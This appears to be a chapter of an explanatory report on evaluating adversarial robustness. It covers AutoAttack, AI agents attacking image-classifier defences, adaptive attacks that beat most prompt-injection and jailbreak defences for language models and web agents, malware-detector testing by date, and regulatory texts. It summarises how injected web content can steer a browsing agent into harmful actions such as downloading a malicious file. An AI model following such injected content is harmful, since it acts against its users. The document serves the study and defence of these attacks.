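Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. Accuracy was lower than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and more than 10% lower for 13 models. As *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes, AutoAttack remains the standard tool of RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers.

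Croce and Hein propose AutoAttack as a minimum test, not as the strongest possible attack. Its procedure is fixed, so developers can build a defence that it can't search properly, whether or not they mean to. AutoAttack can therefore show that a defence is weak, but not that it is strong. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic procedure could replace an attack designed for the specific defence being tested.

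### AI agents as testers

AI agents may be able to automate some of that design work. To test this, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 75 implementations of defences for image classifiers in *AutoAdvExBench*, 51 from real research code and 24 from simplified course exercises. An agent receives a defence's code and 1,000 images, and must alter the images within a set limit so that the defended classifier mislabels them. The agent succeeds if the classifier's accuracy falls below half its ordinary level.

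In the July 2025 version, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that their best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises but only 37% of the real defences. Claude Opus 4 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost equally well on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences and 3.5 Sonnet broke 13%.

Some of the agents' failures to break a defence were not evidence that the defence was robust. In the earlier version of the study, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow software library, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version.

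The 37% figure probably underestimates what agents can do now. In *Claudini* (2026), agents working without human help developed attack algorithms for language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones.

### Twelve defences for language models

Many developers of defences for language models went back to testing with fixed collections of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) re-examined 12 such defences. Some were meant to stop prompt injection, and others to stop jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce content its developer has prohibited. The developers of most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero.

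Nasr and colleagues used large amounts of computing power to run automated searches that revised each attempt based on earlier results. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Their attacks beat most of the defences they tested more than 90% of the time.

| Type of defence | Number tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | 3 | Above 95% for all |
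| Training on known attacks | 3 | 96% to 100% |
| A separate detector | 4 | Above 90% for three, 71% for the fourth |
| A check that depends on a secret | 2 | 95% for one; the other failed in every case |

The defences had looked much stronger in the fixed tests. Two of those that used extra instructions had allowed as few as 1% of the attacks in a standard collection to succeed, and one that trained on known attacks had allowed 2%. The 12 defences faced different tasks, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

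Secrecy added little protection to one of the defences that depended on a secret. Attacks on it succeeded 76% of the time when the search had no information about the defence, and 95% of the time when it had full details of its design.

People were still better attackers than the automated searches. On a shared set of tasks, an automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the contestants collectively succeeded on every task. The comparison favours the contestants because hundreds of people could attempt each task, but a defender may also face hundreds of people.

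Some defences survive adaptive tests. *AutoDojo* (2026) examined ten defences against prompt injection, five of which had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero on one model. Adaptive attacks succeeded more often against four of those five. The exception was Progent, which restricts the actions an agent may take and so can limit the damage without detecting the attack.

### The November 2026 web-agent study

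*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences for AI agents that operate a web browser for their users. The attacker controls part of a page and tries to make the agent do something harmful, such as downloading a malicious file. A non-adaptive attacker uses a fixed page, while an adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and can revise the page over up to 10 rounds.

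Adaptive attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average, both against agents that work from screenshots alone and against agents that also receive a list of the page's buttons and fields. This average is a poor measure of the effect of adapting, because fixed pages already beat most of the defences. Adapting made the most difference against defences that had looked effective. For agents that received the list, the success rate against a detector called SnapGuard rose from 15.9% to 80.6%. Nearly all of SnapGuard's alarms on the fixed pages had come from a single measure of visual complexity.

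Another defence, DeAction, checks whether each action fits the user's task. Adaptive attacks on the same type of agent succeeded 74.1% of the time against it, the lowest rate among the eleven defences. It also raised false alarms in 43 of 60 runs on harmless pages, which means much of its protection came from blocking ordinary work.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained a detector on their attack pages. The fixed attacks' success rate fell from about 90% to zero for both types of agent. But false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1.1% to 38.9% for agents that use screenshots alone, and to 76.7% for the others. The drop to zero also applies only to the kind of page on which the detector had trained.

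Athalye and colleagues liken the final adaptive attack to a model's test data. Once developers change the defence in response, the attack becomes training data, and they need a new attack to test the change.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

Developers can also use adversaries' past behaviour as a test. Malware authors keep changing their programs, so a collection of dated files records how they responded to earlier scanners. A developer can train a scanner on files from before a certain date and test it on later ones.

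Splitting files randomly into training and test sets ignores the order in which they appeared. Suppose a malware author releases 40 versions of a new program in the last month of a collection. If the scanner's developer randomly assigns 80% of all files to the training set, about 32 of the versions will go there and 8 into the test set. The scanner will probably detect those 8 because it was trained on near-copies of them. If the developer instead trains on the earlier files and tests on the last month's, all 40 versions are in the test set. The program is then new to the scanner, as it would have been to a scanner in use when the program first appeared.

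Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) developed TESSERACT to test malware detectors. They required every training file to be older than every test file, harmless and malicious files to come from the same period, and the test set to contain a realistic share of malware. If the harmless and malicious files come from different periods, a model can learn to tell old files from new ones instead of harmless files from malicious ones.

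The share of malware in the test set affects what fraction of a scanner's alarms are correct. Suppose a scanner catches 90% of malware and wrongly flags 1% of harmless files. If half the test files are malicious, about 99% of its alarms are correct. If only 10% are malicious, about 91% are.

Pendlebury and colleagues tested published detectors on about 129,000 Android apps collected over three years. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct and is 1 for a perfect detector. One detector's score fell from 0.91 with a random split to 0.58 with a realistic split by date, and another's fell from 0.83 to 0.32.

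EMBER2024, a 2025 dataset of more than 3.2 million files, also separates training files from later test files. It includes a "challenge" set of malicious files that antivirus products at first failed to detect. These files are a better guide to what gets past scanners than ordinary malware, most of which the products already catch.

The insurer could do the same by training on claims from 2025, using only the labels it had by the end of that year, and testing on claims from 2026. Randomly audited claims would make the best test set, because their labels don't depend on the model's decisions. But even a test on later data can't show how adversaries will respond to a model they haven't yet faced, because the data reflects their responses to the systems then in use.

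### What a failed attack proves

Suppose testers attack a model on 1,000 images and cause errors on 290 of them. A separate method proves that no allowed attack can cause an error on 400 of the others. Errors have been neither found nor ruled out on the remaining 310, so the robust error on these images is between 29% and 60%.

A failed search for weaknesses is stronger evidence of security if the same search finds weaknesses known to exist. Carlini and colleagues recommend trying new attacks on defences known to be broken and on models with deliberate flaws. If the insurer's testers can't find a weakness that its developers planted, their failure to find others means little. Even if they find it, any real weaknesses may be harder to spot.

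Failed attacks can also support a statistical claim, but only about similar attackers. If 60 independent teams attack a model and all fail, the 3/n rule puts the success rate of such teams below 5% with 95% confidence. The result doesn't cover teams with more skill, more time or knowledge of what the first 60 tried.

A certificate, by contrast, covers every attack, present or future, that keeps the change within the stated limit. For randomised smoothing, that limit is typically smaller than a change people can't see, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026). Carlini and colleagues add that certificates apply only to the inputs checked. Since a certificate can't rule out invented claims, the insurer would learn more from a serious attempt to defraud it.

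### What official texts require

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against poisoning and against inputs designed to make a model err. They must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article doesn't specify a test, an attack budget or a maximum error rate.

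The Act originally scheduled these rules to apply to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until no later than December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Many systems that face fabricated inputs fall outside these rules. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes assessing people's creditworthiness, so it would cover the lender's scoring model, but it exempts systems for detecting financial fraud. It also leaves out biometric systems whose only purpose is to confirm that someone is who they claim to be, so it generally would not cover a face check for opening an account.

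NIST takes a different approach in AI 100-2, its 2025 report on adversarial machine learning. The report is voluntary guidance that classifies attacks and defences. It recommends evaluating new defences against strong adaptive attacks, and warns that many earlier defences failed such tests. It doesn't set a pass mark either, so a company that follows both texts still has to decide which adversaries to test against and how much attacker success to tolerate.
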